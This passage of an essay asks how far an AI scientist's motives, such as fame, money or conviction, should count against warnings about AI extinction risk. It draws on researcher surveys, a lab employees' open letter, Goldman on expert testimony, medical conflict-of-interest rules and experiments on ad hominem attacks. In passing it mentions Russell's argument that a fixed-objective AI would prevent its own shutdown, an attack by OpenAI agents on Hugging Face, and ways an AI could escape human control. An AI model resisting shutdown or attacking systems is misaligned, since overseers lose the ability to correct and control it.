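Non-response is a more serious problem, since 85 or 90 per cent of the people invited didn't answer, and self-selection can change results enormously. At a public event about AI and extinction at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. AI Impacts tried to avoid this by keeping its invitation vague. It compared samples of people who did and didn't reply and found few large differences, though women, people who worked in industry and heavily cited researchers were less common among those who replied. Even if every researcher who didn't reply thought there was no danger, the 38 per cent of 2023 respondents who put the chance of something like extinction at 10 per cent or more would still be about a thousand published scientists, and they got no publicity for their answers.

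Many of the researchers surveyed reached a view similar to Hinton's without his fame, so fame is less necessary as an explanation of his view. But some of this agreement exists because Hinton lowered his public figure to allow for colleagues who disagreed with him. His private judgement of more than 50 per cent would put him well towards the gloomy end of the survey. An observer could still attribute the gap between that figure and the typical researcher's 10 per cent to a wish for attention, although Hinton's long experience of neural networks might also explain it.

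Agreement among researchers does not show that their estimates of the risk are right. They have a non-monetary incentive to rate the danger highly, because a field that might end the world seems important. Grace and colleagues point out that they are also experts in AI, not in forecasting, and cite a 2022 study in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Superforecasters earn their reputation through accuracy, so their lower figure is a reason to doubt the higher estimates, though they may know less about AI.

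Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers phrased the question, with much lower answers from those who first saw the odds of some rare events. A survey respondent who answers 5% and a laureate who says 10 to 20% may both be expressing a vague unease as a number that sounds respectable.

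Researchers can also think a danger possible without thinking about it much. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent said that people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Yet 54 per cent called Russell's central argument, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most researchers seem to believe that Russell has identified an important problem, and that the public worries for the wrong reasons.

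They were divided on what to do about it. In December 2024, 34 per cent said faster progress would make them more hopeful about the next five years, and 34 per cent said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer poll in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Opinion may have moved a long way in two years, but the two polls used different questions and perhaps sampled different sorts of people.

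### Warnings from inside the companies

AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. People at such companies also signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures, all from people who work at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the signatories, and by the next day there were more than 1,200. They asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

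Fame can't explain most of the letter's signatures, because reporters named a handful of executives and the ordinary engineers who signed got no publicity. Signing wasn't brave either, because employees who signed were agreeing with their bosses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, and thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

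The signatories also have interests that Hinton lacks. Most presumably own shares in their companies, and an international arrangement that slowed everyone would spare their employer from slowing down alone. In the letter they ask for the ability to slow down, but they don't commit any company to doing so. Someone could sign it whether they thought the risk of catastrophe was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The letter is evidence that concern about the pace of AI is now respectable inside the companies, but poor evidence of how worried any one signatory is.

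Six weeks later some of them were much blunter. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems to human values, answered Coxon's resignation by writing that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported his remark along with Coxon's. Zeteo's collection of these posts gives the time of each one. Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post, when he could hardly have known how far it would spread. Two days later his reply had 40.2 million views. Thomas wrote his post about burning his equity some twenty hours after Hubinger's, when anybody could see that alarm was getting a lot of attention. Thomas may have meant every word, but the timing is better evidence of Hubinger's sincerity than of his.

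Unknown researchers are no longer such a clean comparison with Hinton, because speaking out can now bring them attention too. Before September 2026, an engineer who said he was frightened could expect a few replies from friends, whereas Coxon was on CNN the next day.

Film-makers have also sought out AI researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely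 to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented.

Some interviewees discussed their own motives. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces the danger. He may be right about his work, but he also needs that belief to keep his job with a clear conscience, much as Bengio once needed to believe the danger was far away.

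People inside AI companies seem to see the future differently from those outside. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers use the newest systems months before anyone else, so they may know more. They also spend their days among colleagues who hold the flattering belief that they are building the most important technology in history.

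## How much a motive should count against a warning

If a critic proved that Hinton warns about AI only because he enjoys being interviewed, AI would be exactly as dangerous as before. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and novelist, called a version of this mistake "Bulverism" in an essay of the 1940s. He invented a man called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he never needed to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis gave the example of a man who says he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone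 has to check the accounts rather than study his psychology. It makes sense to ask whether his wishes misled him only if the sum turns out to be wrong.

Anyone in the dispute about AI can commit Bulverism, which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why he holds his view. A critic can attribute Hinton's alarm to a love of an audience, and an admirer of Hinton can attribute LeCun's calm to a reluctance to think he helped build something terrible.

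### When the listener can't check the sum

Lewis's advice assumes that the listener can check the argument. Few people who hear Hinton on television can judge whether an AI system might escape human control, and he rarely has time to give all his reasons. They have to rely on his testimony, so it is fair to ask what might influence it. Samuel Johnson compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to a bolt from a crossbow, which hits just as hard when a child shoots it.

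Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their past record. He says that if the novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, she should trust the unbiased one more. Goldman adds that interests can lead some experts to lie and can also distort the opinions of sincere ones, so proof of Hinton's sincerity wouldn't show that his opinion is unbiased. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives politicians much the same list, phrased as questions.

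Hinton and LeCun don't meet Goldman's conditions, because a critic can find a reward for either of them. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what novices should do when all the experts may be biased or nobody can tell which ones are, and he suspects this is usually the case. Goldman's rule works better for Hinton and Jensen Huang. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, Hinton says that people like Huang who see no chance of damage "have a large financial interest in not slowing down". Angelo reports that LeCun made the same kind of argument about jobs, telling people not to listen to chief executives because they have a "vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Both points are reasonable, although LeCun also chairs a company that will do better if those products disappoint.

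A motive weakens a warning because it makes the warning likely even when there is no danger. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of serious danger is 10 per cent. She thinks a disinterested expert would warn 80 per cent of the time if the danger were serious and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. His warning is eight times as likely if the danger is serious, so it should raise her estimate to 47 per cent. For an expert who likes attention, those figures might be 90 and 60 per cent. His warning is only one and a half times as likely if the danger is serious, so it raises her estimate to 14 per cent. If he would warn whether or not the danger were serious, she learns nothing from his warning and her estimate stays at 10 per cent.

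She has no reason to go below 10 per cent, however vain he is, because his vanity isn't evidence that AI is safe. But she should lower her estimate if an expert who would enjoy the attention a warning brings says nothing. With the same figures, his silence would take her from 10 per cent to under 3.

Goldman applies similar reasoning to experts who agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a listener who has heard one follower learns nothing more by hearing others. A second expert's agreement adds something only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. The second expert can meet this condition without working alone, for example by listening to the first expert's reasons, looking for objections the first had missed, and finding that they fail. Bengio says he did roughly this in 2023, when he hoped somebody would talk him out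 of his fear. If he remembers it accurately, his agreement adds something to Hinton's, even though he drew on one of Hinton's lectures.

### Numbers and arguments

A motive matters most when the listener has only the speaker's word. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is such a case, because he gives no calculation that a listener could check for bias. Someone who distrusts his motives can reasonably ignore the difference between his figure and a colleague's 5 per cent.

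Russell's motives hardly matter to his argument that a machine with a fixed objective would stop people from switching it off. A critic might ask whether anybody would build a machine with one fixed objective, or whether chatbots have objectives in this sense, but the answers would be the same even if Russell wanted applause. Hinton's motives matter just as little when he mentions the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself has said what its agents did.

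Many warnings fall between these two. A listener may follow the outline of an argument but be unable to judge a technical step it depends on. Goldman suggests watching how the experts answer each other. If one always has a reply to the other's evidence, and the other often has none, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't assess the replies. He warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The same problem arises with scientists with years of practice on television.

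Motives matter a little even when every step of an argument is sound, because the speaker chooses which arguments to give. A scientist could mislead his audience by accurately describing three ways an AI system could escape control but leaving out the two best reasons to think people would notice in time. Checking his argument wouldn't reveal the omission, but reading someone with the opposite incentive probably would.

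### How medicine handles motives

Medical journals and committees have had to make rules about motives. *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions*, a paper on French case law, gives a widely used definition of a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one, such as the health of patients. The secondary interest can be money, but also professional advancement or a wish to favour friends.

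Researchers have measured the effect of money. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The evidence about fame and belief is thinner. *Understanding “interests”*, a 2025 paper, counts the desire for status, respect and reputation among non-financial interests. It says that researchers have studied the effects of such interests less than those of money, but that there is growing evidence that they cause problems too.

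The editors of the journal PLoS Medicine argued in 2008 that non-financial interests, which can be personal, political, academic, ideological or religious, deserve attention. As *Editors Should Declare Conflicts of Interest* recounts, they noted that several disputes brought before the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, involved such interests. In a 2009 editorial, *An Unbiased Scientific Record Should Be Everyone's Agenda*, the editors describe publishing a study that found execution by lethal injection unreliable. They told readers that they all opposed the death penalty, so a reader who supported it could look harder at the study.

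In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy of the University of Sydney argue against treating such interests as conflicts. They say there is substantial evidence that money causes systematic bias, and that grouping every other interest with money confuses the question of what to do. They begin with a 2005 case brought against Imperial Tobacco on a smoker's behalf, in which the Scottish judge thought the company's highly paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones. By that reasoning, a listener should trust Huang, who sells chips, over Hinton, who believes in a cause. Bero and Grundy would still manage beliefs and loyalties, but separately from financial conflicts, through fair representation and accountability.

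In a 2018 article in the medical journal JAMA, John Ioannidis and John Trepanowski argued that nutrition researchers should declare their advocacy, and even their own diets where relevant. For example, a committed vegan who publishes on the harms of meat would disclose being vegan. Researchers still disagree, and *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, a 2024 paper, describes views that range from barring people with financial conflicts from expert committees, with no mention of other kinds of conflict, to treating intellectual commitments as a problem in their own right.

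Bero and Grundy are right that nobody is free of interests, and a rule that disqualified everyone with opinions about AI would leave only people who had never thought about it. But their distinction doesn't show that belief is harmless. *Beyond Money*, a paper on doctors who refuse treatments for reasons of conscience, suggests that moral interests may distort judgement more than money does. People want to preserve their integrity and to be recognised by others who share their convictions. A scientist who regards warning as his duty, and whose friends agree, has both interests.

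NICE, the British body that writes clinical guidelines, has a definition of personal non-pecuniary interests that could serve as a model for what AI scientists declare. The definition, reproduced in *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, includes a clear opinion reached through research, a public statement that others could reasonably see as prejudging the evidence, and holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. Under it, Hinton would have to declare his public estimates since 2023, the open letters he has signed and his advice to a safety institute at Toronto. Bengio would declare that LawZero's research matters only if AI is dangerous. Russell would declare a book and a research programme built on one argument about danger, and LeCun would declare years of calling the fears preposterous and a company that is betting against language models.

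Almost all the information on a disclosure form is already public. The form has no question about wanting fame, so a vain scientist and a modest one would give the same answers. The most useful entry would be a dated list of the scientist's earlier estimates of the risk from AI, with the reason for each change. Readers could then check whether the estimates changed because of new evidence or because the scientist was addressing a different audience.

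### What audiences do with a motive

If audiences overreact to motives, declaring one could harm an honest scientist more than he deserves. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested this on 439 American college students and then on 199 adults from across the country. Everyone read twelve invented or obscure scientific claims, each from a named researcher. In one, a Dr Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six claims appeared alone, and each of the other six came with a sentence attacking the research, the researcher or both. Participants rated how far they favoured or opposed each claim on a six-point scale, and Barnes and colleagues used the ratings to measure how far each kind of attack lowered support.

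| What the extra sentence alleged | Students: points lost | Adults: points lost |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The researcher faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The researcher had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
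| Colleagues think the researcher is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the top four rows and the small losses in the bottom two could be due to chance. Hearing that Dr Martinez had been a paid consultant for the powder's manufacturer did about as much damage as hearing that he had faked his data. That is surely too much, since a consultant's study may be good, while faked data are worthless. Barnes and colleagues don't say how much a conflict ought to count, and they accept that an attack on a scientist's motives isn't always a fallacy.

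The experiment tested a financial motive, not a desire for attention. Participants had also never heard of Dr Martinez, whereas many people already have an opinion of Hinton. If the pattern still carries over to Hinton, questioning his motives will hurt his credibility more than questioning his competence, even though competence is easier to check.

Some attacks also seem fairer than they are. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes two experiments in which people read dialogues and rated how reasonable the second speaker's reply was. The results supported the researchers' prediction that plain abuse would seem less unreasonable when it looked like a challenge to someone's authority. Kampmark's question about what AI's critics stand to gain is a legitimate challenge of this kind. His remark about Hinton "preening himself" is closer to abuse, and a reader who has just accepted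 the question may not notice the difference.

In a 1966 experiment on speakers who argue against their own interest, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument that courts and prosecutors should have more power, or that they should have less. Some participants believed the argument came from a prosecutor, and others believed it came from a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which would have suited him. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so.

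An inventor who warns against his own invention benefits from the same effect, which may be one reason audiences take Hinton so seriously. He deserves some of that trust, since he has had to say that his life's work may do terrible harm. But the criminal might have hoped that a parole board would read his views, and a listener who considers only what Hinton loses by giving his warning will likewise miss what he gains.

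Neither experiment was about AI. A direct test would give people the same warning, with the same probability, from a retired pioneer, an unknown engineer and the head of an AI company, and tell half of them what the speaker gains by it. It would show which motives make people believe a warning less, but not which motives should. In the experiment with the invented climate scientist, most kinds of advocacy hardly affected his credibility, so listeners might mind less if a speaker is promoting a cause than if he is being paid.

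### Judging the predictions instead

Huang's main complaint about Hinton doesn't depend on motive. On The Ezra Klein Show in September 2026, he said that the 10 per cent figure was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He said that people who predict doom have a "horrible" track record, and he thinks they do harm by scaring young people away from college.

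Hinton agrees with some of this. He told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess", according to Scribner, and he told NDTV in September that his range was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. In the October interview where he compared AI to a bus that might crash, he said that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk", according to Common Dreams. Ajker Patrika reports that he added that we may not know exactly how serious it is.

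If Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent only means "serious", nobody should read much into the gap between the two numbers, and it makes little sense to ask whether he has shaded it by five points. That reading also makes his claim harder to refute, which a critic might fairly call convenient. But the claim still rules out a risk of one in a million, so anyone who thinks the risk is that small disagrees with him.

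Huang's own claims have no better support. He calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), and NDTV Profit reports that he puts the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at zero, an estimate that needs research behind it as much as any other.

Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Today only a specialist can say whether an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. A person who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. Hinton's forecast about radiologists can now be checked in this way, but his extinction estimate never will be.

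Geoffrey Hinton now calls his 2016 forecast, which gave radiologists five years, "way early." He gives two reasons in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026). The first is that demand for health care is elastic, so when AI made scans cheaper and faster to read, hospitals did more scans instead of employing fewer doctors. The second is that he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a post where he only read scans.

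Huang, who often uses this example, told a conference in May 2026 that the forecast was partly right because AI had spread through all of radiology, according to El Observador's *Por qué el jefe de Nvidia mira a los radiólogos* (2026). But The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* notes that there is still a shortage of radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by Jones and Patrick O'Donnell (2026), says the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists run the scanners, and Hinton was talking about doctors, so the figure doesn't directly refute him, but it fits the explanation that hospitals are doing more scans.

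Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists is a reason to trust him less on whether people would lose control of a very intelligent AI than on how intelligent AI will become, because keeping control depends on how institutions respond. It is also one case in which he overestimated the effects of his own technology, and a critic could reasonably expect him to do so again.

But Huang went too far when, as Ajker Patrika quotes him, he said that all of Hinton's predictions had proved wrong. In 2009 a reviewer told Bengio that his paper did not belong at a machine-learning conference because it was about neural networks. In 2012 Hinton and his students built an image-recognition program that far outperformed its rivals, and the field came to accept his view. Hinton has also underestimated AI. Until shortly before 2023, he thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away.

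LeCun has underestimated language models. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. By the end of that year ChatGPT could usually answer such questions. LeCun could reply that a right answer isn't the same as understanding, and many researchers would agree with him. But anyone could check his example, and those who did would have thought him wrong.

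This counts against his confidence that language models are a dead end, and less against his separate belief that engineers will make AI safe. He has also made a much bigger prediction, that AI companies will no longer be betting mainly on language models by the spring of 2027. If they still are, he will have been wrong about that too, and his critics won't need to bring up his motives to argue against him.
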